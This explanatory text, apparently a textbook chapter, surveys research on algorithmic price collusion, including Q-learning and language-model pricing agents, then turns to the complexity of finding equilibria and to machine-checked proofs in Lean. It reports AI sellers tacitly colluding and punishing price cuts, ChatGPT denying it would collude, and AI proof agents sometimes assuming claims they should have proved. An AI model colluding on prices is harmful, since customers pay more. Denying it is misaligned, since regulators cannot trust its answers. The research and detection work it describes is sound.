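The sellers face a social dilemma. Each gains 7.5 by undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price, but both earn more at monopoly prices than in the one-shot equilibrium. If they meet repeatedly and use grim trigger, monopoly prices are an equilibrium when δ is at least (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.4.

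A market designer wants to prevent this because customers lose more than the sellers gain. When prices rise from 1.47 to 1.92, the share of customers who buy falls from 94 to 73 per cent. The sellers together gain about 23, while the customers lose the equivalent of 39.

Calvano and colleagues measure collusion with a profit-gain index:

(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

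The index is 0 in the competitive equilibrium and 1 under monopoly. If each seller earns 28, the index is (28 − 22.3)/(33.7 − 22.3) = 0.5. Small increases above the competitive price raise it quickly. If both sellers charge 1.60, less than a third of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, the index is already 0.43.

### How Q-learning sellers behave

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which an algorithm keeps a table of how much profit it expects, now and later, from each action in each situation. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, each seller chose among 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 225 possible pairs, the table had 3,375 entries. In each period, the algorithm did the following:

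1. It found the row for the previous period's two prices.
2. It charged the price with the highest entry in that row or, to explore, a random price.
3. It observed its profit and the rival's new price.
4. It replaced the entry for the price it had charged with (1 − α) × the old entry + α × (profit + δ × the highest entry in the new row).

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the next period's profit. δ plays the same role as the continuation probability in a repeated game. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. Suppose the old entry is 600, the profit is 30 and the highest entry in the new row is 620. The new entry is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (30 + 0.95 × 620), or about 603.

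At first, the algorithms set every price at random. The chance of a random price fell to 14 per cent after 500,000 periods and 2 per cent after a million. The algorithms had no information about costs or demand, could not communicate and were not instructed to collude.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of algorithms, each until neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The index averaged 0.85, and it stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 when they varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration. The average fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. In older laboratory experiments, people often colluded in pairs, rarely in groups of three and almost never in larger groups.

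High prices alone don't prove that the algorithms had learned to collude, since the algorithms might just have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. The researchers therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and then let both follow their learned strategies. When both had been charging 1.78, the other algorithm responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the algorithm that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

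This punishment is milder than grim trigger, which would not have lasted through training. Both algorithms tried random prices for a long time, and under grim trigger the first random price cut would have ended cooperation.

The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment possible or worthwhile. Without memory of past prices, the algorithms set almost competitive prices. When δ was 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from the limited choice of prices.

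The main practical objection is that Q-learning is slow. At one typical setting, the algorithms needed 850,000 periods to settle, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but much of what the algorithm learns applies only to the rival it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained algorithms new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

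### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw its cost, both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The prompt gave maximising long-run profit as the goal and did not mention collusion.

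The researchers compared two prompts. One repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability. The other encouraged the agent to try risky or aggressive options and noted that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits were close to the monopoly level with the first prompt, while each seller earned 28.6 on average with the second, an index of 0.55. When asked, agents with the first prompt also answered that lower prices sell more, so the difference came from the prompt's emphasis and not from new information.

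Fish and colleagues added an instruction to the second prompt telling the agents to value early profits more than later ones, which should make collusion harder. But the average price hardly changed (1.685 compared with 1.689), and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. Average profit was 27.19, so the index was (27.19 − 22.29)/(33.75 − 22.29) = 0.43. GPT-5.2 therefore colluded less profitably than GPT-4 had with the same prompt. However, the average price was 1.79, which would have given an index of 0.89 if both sellers had charged it steadily. The agents probably lost profit because their prices were uneven or sometimes higher than even a monopolist would charge. Those mistakes also harmed customers, so a low profit index doesn't always mean low prices.

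How a firm connects a model to the market matters as much as the prompt. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested sellers of identical goods, where theory predicts prices near marginal cost. Agents that read both sellers' full price history and chose one price each period kept prices high. A second type of agent saw only a summary of past results and updated a set of probabilities over prices every 25 periods. Pairs of these agents moved towards the competitive price.

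Bichler and colleagues also ran markets of conventional learning algorithms. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB had reached competitive prices. These results don't show that conventional algorithms are safe when goods are identical, because the seven algorithms that the paper reports in detail don't include Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers reached an index above 0.77 even with identical goods.

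### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. There was no public record of which stations used it, so the researchers inferred this from changes in how each station set its prices.

Two of the researchers describe the method in Clark and Ershov (2023), an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, they found the week when each of four measures changed most sharply: how often the station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals, how it responded to the price of crude oil, and how it responded to local weather. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met the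 test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits when the software became available.

Comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, since a well-run station might both buy the software and earn more. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had, because a brand's head office may subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) by about 15 per cent.

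Assad and colleagues found that, among stations that adopted the software, margins rose only at those with local competitors. If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, stations without local competitors should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did.

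An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), gives separate figures for markets with two stations. Margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38 per cent, when both stations adopted pricing algorithms, and did not change when only one did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the algorithms needing time to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but not to match an increase. The draft used three measures instead of four and classed about 30 per cent of stations as adopters, so its figures are not fully comparable with the published ones.

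The pattern across markets is hard to explain unless the algorithms affected competition, but it is weaker evidence that they learned to collude on their own. The researchers could not see which software a station used, so they could not rule out that two rivals had bought the same program from one supplier, which could have pooled their data. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of the software that stations use.

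### Punishment or learning error?

The main evidence that algorithms keep prices high by learning to punish undercutting comes from Calvano and colleagues, who forced algorithms to cut their prices. Other researchers think algorithms may instead fail to learn that undercutting is profitable. In their paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Abada and Lambin simulated algorithms that buy and sell electricity stored in batteries. They argue that seemingly collusive results can come from too little exploration rather than sophisticated strategies. Hadfield and Koh report that forcing the algorithms to explore more pushed prices towards the competitive level.

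For example, suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price, with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section, and each records only its average payoff from each price. As in the calculation for agents that face a near-copy, the high price looks better if the sellers make the same choice in more than three quarters of rounds. Neither seller punishes price cuts, and either could gain by cutting its price alone, but they haven't learned this because they have rarely chosen different prices.

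UCB may be an example of this. When two UCB algorithms competed in Bichler and colleagues' experiment, prices stayed near the maximum, although each algorithm learned only from its own profits and did not use the rival's price. UCB picks prices by a fixed rule, without random experiments, so two copies could easily choose the same prices at the same time.

Itay Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji found a related problem in simulated financial markets. Hadfield and Koh explain that random price movements can make aggressive trading look unprofitable, so the algorithms stop trying it and all trade cautiously. Goldstein, Dou and Ji don't attribute all collusion to such errors. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers find automated financial traders will collude with each other* reports that they found a combination of "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

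Insufficient exploration doesn't explain Calvano and colleagues' results well. Their index tended to be highest when exploration was extensive, and the algorithms could seldom have gained much by changing strategy. But their test covers only behavior after training, so it doesn't show how the algorithms learned that behavior. Learning errors could lead two algorithms to high prices, and punishment could then keep them there.

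Language models don't fully fit either explanation. When Fish and colleagues replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, those agents raised their prices by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. So written concerns about price wars do affect the agents' pricing. But the measured retaliation was weak. With the prompt that produced the highest prices, an agent lowered its price by only about 0.10 for each 1.00 its rival had cut.

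If rivals responded the same way to large price cuts, a seller that undercut the monopoly price for one period would gain about 7 immediately and lose less than 3 later. The agents would then be avoiding a price war even though their rivals would barely have retaliated. This caution may come from business texts in their training data, although Fish and colleagues consider its origin an open question.

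### Detection and the law

Authorities can test whether an algorithm keeps prices high by punishing rivals that cut theirs. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies and courts demand a firm's algorithm and run it in a simulated copy of the market, which they could never do with a human manager. An algorithm that responds to a rival's price cut with a short price war would fail the test.

An algorithm that has merely failed to explore would pass, even if customers pay just as much. To detect this failure, the authority would have to check whether the firm could earn more by charging less. Abada and Lambin suggest intervening while the algorithms learn. Firms could also earn more by correcting the error themselves, so the high prices it causes may not last.

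An authority would have to test the whole system as the firm uses it. Inspecting a language model's instructions is not enough, because prices also depend on what history the agent sees and how it submits its prices, as Bichler and colleagues found. Asking the model doesn't help either. ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

Even if a test revealed punishment, the firm might not have broken the law. Clark and Ershov explained in 2023 that competition law in most countries targets agreements between firms. Under those rules, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own commits no offence, even if the software learns to collude without communicating.

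Legal action has therefore concentrated on software that competitors share. By 2023, plaintiffs had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued the company in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025 that would stop the software from using competitors' recent private data to set rents. In 2025 a US appeals court ruled against hotel guests in Las Vegas, finding that the hotels' separate licences for the same pricing software did not in themselves restrain trade.

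Prosecutors have also warned firms that they remain responsible for what their software does. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

Researchers disagree about how urgent the problem is. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) examined Q-learning and concluded that sellers would have to synchronise their algorithms so closely that they would probably need an explicit agreement. They see no reason yet for authorities to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms, except those that firms use to run a cartel or design to collude. This is a reasonable objection to the Q-learning experiments, but it applies less to language models, which reached high prices within 300 periods without special training.

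### Making collusion harder

A market designer can also try to remove the conditions that support collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these conditions with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, while short-sighted agents mainly pursued immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level (%) |
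|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 22 |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10 |
| **Two agents with unequal access to market data** | 7 |
| **A patient agent and a Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning** | 8 |
| **Three patient agents** | 36 |
| **Four patient agents** | 11 |
| **Five patient agents** | 3 |
| **A larger and a smaller model, both patient** | 21 |

Differences between sellers usually lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The increase with three sellers is surprising, though the competitive price is normally lower with more sellers, which may explain part of it.

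The result on data supports the Justice Department's approach to RealPage, but it also points to a problem with making prices public. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time. The government introduced this rule partly because it feared tacit collusion. The data that helps drivers find cheap petrol also lets pricing software detect a rival's price cut immediately.

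Hiding prices from rivals for a short time would probably not help. Suppose the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market use grim trigger but notice a price cut only after *k* periods. This delay has the same effect as slow news of a defection in a reputation system. High prices remain an equilibrium as long as δ^*k* is at least the threshold without a delay, here about 0.4. With a δ of 0.95, this holds for delays of up to 18 periods, which is only an hour and a half if prices change every five minutes. A seller may also notice a price cut sooner, because it loses customers when its rival undercuts it.

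## Checking economic models by machine

An authority that tests a pricing algorithm in a simulated market learns how the algorithm behaves in the situations tested. Computer science also has methods that cover every situation a model allows, but how well they work depends on the task. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed set of strategies is an equilibrium, but finding one can take far longer. Proving a theorem about a whole class of games, such as second-price auctions, takes ingenuity, though a computer can then check every step of the proof.

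### Checking a proposed equilibrium

To check a proposed equilibrium in which each player picks a single action, we compare each player's payoff with what that player would get by switching to each alternative action. With *n* players and *m* actions each, this takes *n*(*m* − 1) comparisons. In the quality game of the first section, two agents choose among eight levels, so 14 comparisons confirm that both choosing 0 is an equilibrium. With 20 players and 10 actions each, 180 comparisons are enough, although the players have 10²⁰ possible combinations of actions.

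Searching through all those combinations is impractical and may find nothing, because some games have an equilibrium only if the players randomise. In those games, the searcher has to work out which actions each player uses and with what probability.

Ramos and Soria (2026), in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, use Pokémon card tournaments to illustrate the difference between checking an equilibrium and finding out whether it is the only one. Players in these tournaments choose a deck before the first round. Ramos and Soria took the win rates between 14 popular decks from tournament records, and a Python program proposed an equilibrium mix of decks. Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a proof, then confirmed that no deck would do better against that mix than the mix itself. This check used 14 × 14 = 196 win rates. To find out whether a slightly adjusted version of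 the game had only one symmetric equilibrium, another Python program went through all 16,383 sets of decks that players might use. With 50 decks, the check would need 2,500 win rates, while the number of sets would exceed 10¹⁵.

### Why finding one is hard

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise. The theorem does not give an efficient way to find one. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube.

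The difficulty resembles following a very long path through a finite collection of points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow into it and one out of it, and we start at a point that has an arrow out but none in. As we follow the arrows, we can never come back to a point we have visited, since that would require a second arrow into it or an arrow into the start. The path must therefore end somewhere. Each step is easy to compute, but if each point's label has 100 binary digits, the path may have up to 2¹⁰⁰ points, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

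PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated efficiently into finding an end of such a path. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in the class and an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts. Some three-player games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, and finding an exact equilibrium with three players is complete for a class called FIXP, which is at least as hard as PPAD.

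Even approximate equilibria may be hard to compute. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the best efficient algorithm for two players guarantees only that neither can gain more than about 0.31 by deviating. The paper proves that with enough players, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even that each player's gain from deviating is at most 0.99, provided that the path problem takes close to exponential time, which is a conjecture about PPAD. Recent preprints from OpenAI and from Anthropic's Claude report refutations of a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, but Deng and colleagues explain that the reported algorithms save too little time to contradict the PPAD conjecture directly.

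### Why finding the best one is harder still

Agents that want to cooperate need a good equilibrium, but Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP.

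*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but no known method is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300.

We can encode this task in a two-player game. Each player names a Facebook user. If they name two people who are friends, each gets 1 point. If they name the same person, each gets 2. Otherwise they get nothing. Instead of naming anyone, a player can guess whom the other will name. A correct guess takes 301 points from the other player, and a wrong guess has no effect. If both players guess, both get nothing.

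Suppose a group of 300 mutual friends exists and each player names one of its members at random, with equal probability. The average payoff is 299/300 × 1 + 1/300 × 2 = 301/300. Guessing also pays 301/300 on average, and naming someone outside the group pays at most 1, so this is an equilibrium. In any equilibrium, the threat of a guess stops the players from naming the same few people too often. So no equilibrium gives the two players a higher average, and they can reach 301/300 only if such a group exists. Anyone who could quickly find the best equilibrium of this game could therefore quickly tell whether the group exists.

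Other requirements on the equilibrium can have a similar effect. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) considers equilibria in which players give positive probability to all their best replies. With three or more players, deciding whether a game has such an equilibrium is at least as hard as any problem in NP, even if the payoffs always sum to zero.

All these results depend on unproven assumptions, because nobody has shown that NP contains any problem without an efficient algorithm. They also concern the hardest games of each kind. Efficient algorithms exist for two-player games of pure conflict. Michael Littman and Peter Stone showed in 2005 that an efficient algorithm can also find an equilibrium when two players repeat a game indefinitely, because it can construct the threats of punishment directly. But in a large one-off game without helpful structure,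 economists have little reason to predict that agents will reach an equilibrium that their own computers couldn't find.

### Searching every state of a model

Model checking automatically searches all the states a formal model of a system can reach, to test whether a stated property holds. Engineers use it routinely for hardware and embedded control systems. It also works for repeated-game strategies, as long as they have few states.

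Suppose two players of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma plan to punish each defection with two rounds of defection and then forgive. Each player follows these rules:

| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | Cooperate | Trust | Two rounds left |
| **Two rounds left** | Defect | One round left | One round left |
| **One round left** | Defect | Trust | Trust |

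We want the players to recover if one of them defects by mistake. In words, the property is that whenever a mistake occurs, both players cooperate in some later round. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about time, it is

G(mistake → F(c₁ ∧ c₂)),

where G means "at every point", F means "now or at some later point", and c₁ and c₂ mean that players 1 and 2 cooperate.

The two players have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of states. If the model allows a single mistake, it must also record whether the mistake has happened, which makes 18. A model checker can search these instantly, and it finds that the property fails:

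| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Defects by mistake | Cooperates |
| **2** | Cooperates | Defects |
| **3** | Defects | Defects |
| **4** | Defects | Cooperates |
| **5** | Cooperates | Defects |

Player 1 treats the punishment in round 2 as a new offence and retaliates, and player 2 then does the same. Round 5 repeats round 2, so the cycle never ends. Each player averages 4/3 points per round instead of 2. Both players can prevent this by starting the two rounds of defection after any defection, including their own. They then finish at the same time and return to cooperation.

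The number of states limits the method. Forty players with three states each have 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, combinations. A strategy that depends on the last ten rounds of a two-player game needs about a million states. A language model's behaviour depends on its input text, and there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A model checker therefore has to use a much simplified description of a language model.

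### Checking what players can and will do

The search for the feud took both players' strategies as given. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed alternating-time temporal logic, which instead describes what a group of players can guarantee whatever the others do. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G(c₁ ∧ c₂) is true because players 1 and 2 together have strategies that guarantee permanent cooperation. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ F c₂ is false because player 1 alone cannot guarantee that player 2 ever cooperates. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) cites tools including MCMAS, which checks models of multi-agent systems, and PRISM-games, which also handles chance, simultaneous moves and equilibria.

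Two players who can cooperate may still prefer to defect. In the corrected version of the punishment plan, a player who defects gains 1 point at once and loses 1 in each of the next two rounds. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, cooperating is at least as good as defecting only when δ + δ² ≥ 1, so δ must be at least about 0.62. Rational verification accounts for such incentives by testing whether a property holds when the players choose equilibrium strategies. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) notes that it can be difficult or impossible to model the behaviour of robots and human users in detail. A modeller can instead assume what their goals are.

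The Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), described in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), takes a model of the system, a goal for each agent and a claim to check, with the goals and the claim written in linear temporal logic (LTL). EVE can determine whether the claim holds in at least one Nash equilibrium and whether it holds in all of them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with patient players, permanent cooperation occurs in some equilibria but not in all. A designer who checked only that cooperation occurs in some equilibrium could therefore deploy agents that settle into permanent defection.

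EVE's goals are also cruder than payoffs, because an agent either achieves an LTL goal or doesn't. Rational verification takes much more computation than ordinary model checking, and *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) calls this a key barrier to its wider use.

### Proving that honesty pays in an auction

A model checker can confirm that honest bidding is best for three bidders who choose among 50 possible bids. A theorem about any number of bidders and any bids needs a proof. William Vickrey proved in 1961 that honest bidding is best in every second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Let *v* be a bidder's value and *p* the highest bid from anyone else:

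- If *v* is above *p*, an honest bid wins and gains *v* − *p*. Any other bid either wins at the same price or loses and gains nothing.
- If *v* is below *p*, an honest bid loses and gains nothing. Any other bid either loses as well or wins at a price above *v*.
- If *v* equals *p*, every bid gains nothing.

A human reader accepts this at once, but a proof assistant needs a statement without gaps. The table is based on the description of the theorem in *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* (2013).

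| Informal statement | What the formal statement has to specify |
|---|---|
| **The highest bidder wins** | One winner, even if several bidders tie for the highest bid |
| **The winner pays the second-highest bid** | The price is the highest of the other bids, so at least two bidders must take part |
| **Bidders care about their gains** | The winner's payoff is value minus price, and losers pay nothing and get zero |
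| **Honesty is best** | The honest bid does at least as well as every other bid, against every combination of rival bids |

If *u* is a bidder's payoff and *r* stands for all the rival bids, the last row becomes

*u*(*v*, *r*) ≥ *u*(*b*, *r*) for every bidder, every *v*, every *b* and every *r*.

*An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) works through a formal proof in Isabelle, an older proof assistant. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013) covers auctions in which people bid on bundles of goods and each winner pays the cost their presence imposes on the others, like the toll in the section on marginal cost. The researchers used Isabelle to generate a program from the verified design. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) starts instead from an auction's code and verifies that honest bidding is best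 under it.

Users of a proof assistant don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step, and *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) adds that other software can check an exported proof independently. This matters more now that language models write most new formal proofs, because a model may write thousands of lines that nobody wants to read.

### Nash's theorem in Lean

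*Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) gives a complete, machine-checked proof of Nash's theorem in 4,768 lines. The proof rests on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a triangle, the theorem states that any continuous rule sending each point to a point in the same triangle leaves at least one point where it is. Nash's rule takes the players' current probabilities and shifts each player towards actions that would do better. If the rule leaves the probabilities unchanged, no player has a better action, so the players are in equilibrium.

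To prove Brouwer's theorem, Lyu and Li lay a fine grid over the triangle and use it to define a finite set of "rooms" joined by "doors". An outside door leads into exactly one room, and every inside door joins exactly two. Someone who enters from outside and uses only doors of a certain type never has a choice of route. The walk must therefore end, and it ends in a room whose points the rule hardly moves. Finer grids give better approximations, which lead to an exact fixed point in the limit.

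This walk is the same kind of path as in the definition of PPAD. The proof that an equilibrium exists also suggests a way to find one, but the walk may pass through an enormous number of rooms.

### Two libraries with the same name

Two groups independently released Lean libraries for economics and computer science in mid-2026, and both called theirs EconCSLib. In one of them, by Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026), human experts choose and check the main definitions, while AI tools help with the proofs. The library defines a game using only each player's strategies and the payoffs, and adds assumptions, such as a finite number of strategies, only in theorems that need them.

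The library has more than 40,000 lines and 1,300 theorems and lemmas. It includes Vickrey's auction and the deferred acceptance procedure for matching students with schools. It also stores open problems as exact statements without proofs. One is whether a set of indivisible items can always be divided so that nobody would envy another person's share after any single item is removed from it. The answer is yes for up to three people and unknown for four or more. AI systems can work on the formal statement directly, and Lean can check any proof they propose.

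*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) starts from research papers instead of shared definitions. An AI agent reads a paper, translates its definitions and theorems into Lean, and writes proofs until Lean accepts them. By July 2026 the library contained 20 fully formalised papers, 4 partly formalised ones and 986,391 lines of code. Garg wrote none of the code by hand. Formalising the first 13 papers, along with work in progress on about five more, would have cost roughly 16,000 dollars at the listed price for computation.

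Formalisation revealed several errors. A paper on recommendation systems was missing a factor of 2 in one bound, though its main result still holds with the correction. A theorem that a certain variance in ratings always falls is false when a product gets only good ratings or only bad ones, because the variance is then already zero. A proof about fair division used a minimum where it needed a maximum. Some theorems were true but had incorrect proofs, and the AI agent found new proofs.

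Garg found no fatal mistakes, but the sample is not typical of published research. Fourteen of the 20 fully formalised papers are Garg's own, and the other six are prominent papers that many people had already studied.

### Proofs about programs that read each other

Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to study the programs from the section on players that can read one another's code. They settled what happens when DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, meets CupodBot, which defects only if it can prove that its opponent will. Andrew Critch and colleagues had posed the question in 2022.

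The answer comes from a symmetry between the two programs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, and vice versa. The researchers designed the programs' proof system so that the same swap turns every valid proof into another valid proof of equal length. When the two programs play each other, the swap turns each program into the other and reverses both moves. They must therefore make opposite moves, so exactly one of them cooperates. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

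The work also exposed an error in the 2022 paper about a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". DIMCID defects against every opponent if it can search long enough proofs, but Critch and colleagues wrote that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. If DIMCID could prove that it will defect, it could also prove the statement, because the "if" part would be false, and so it would defect. By Löb's theorem, which also lets two DupocBots cooperate, it follows that DIMCID can prove that it will defect, and it does.

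AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. A reader who trusts Lean and an existing library of logic has to check only ten definitions to trust the results. Some pairings remain open. If an opponent cooperates only because its own proof search failed, DupocBot needs a proof that the search fails, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within the limit.

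### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone translating a theorem about second-price auctions writes that honest bidding is best when all rivals bid honestly, and forgets the case in which they don't. This weaker statement is also true, so a proof of it would pass Lean's check. But the proof wouldn't show a principal that honest bidding is best when their agent faces dishonest rivals.

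Garg reports that translation errors are the most common problem. Sometimes the AI agent wrote a theorem that assumed a claim it should have proved. To catch such errors, one language model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. Models can miss the same errors, however, and human reviewers had assessed only 10 of the 865 definitions and theorems across all 24 papers, and were uncertain about 2 of them. Checking is difficult partly because a statement that looks right can depend on a definition elsewhere in the library, such as that of a convex function.

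The same concern applies to mathematics more widely. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) discusses proofs that OpenAI's AI system produced. It cites Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, who argue that a Lean formalisation does not correspond to the proof in ordinary language. Bei and colleagues' approach is slower but reduces this risk, because experts check each shared definition once and others can reuse it.

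### From the model to the agent

Even a correctly translated theorem is only as useful as the model it describes. The Pokémon equilibrium is exact for the recorded win rates, which are estimates. When Ramos and Soria varied the win rates 10,000 times within their margins of error, the equilibrium used the same set of decks in only 2.1 per cent of cases.

The players also didn't follow the equilibrium. The most popular deck, Dragapult, made up 15.5 per cent of entries, although the equilibrium never uses it. It would win only 46.7 per cent of its matches against the popular decks, including itself. Ramos and Soria point out that their model covers single matches and leaves out reasons that might favour a deck across a whole tournament.

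Trained agents can depart from a theorem in the same way. Honest bidding is provably best in a second-price auction, yet Claude Sonnet 5 bid far from its true values when Zhu and colleagues reworded the payment rule. Duclaux and colleagues also acknowledge a gap between their small programs and large neural networks. Experiments and simulation are needed to test whether a particular agent behaves as a theorem assumes.

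Verification is most useful for the parts of a system that people write as explicit rules. An auctioneer can prove that its program charges the right price for any set of bids, including bids from agents that behave strangely. Verification can also cover a player if the agent writes a short program to play in its place, as in the experiments of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner and of Willis and colleagues. A model checker could have found the endless feud in such a program before anyone deployed it.
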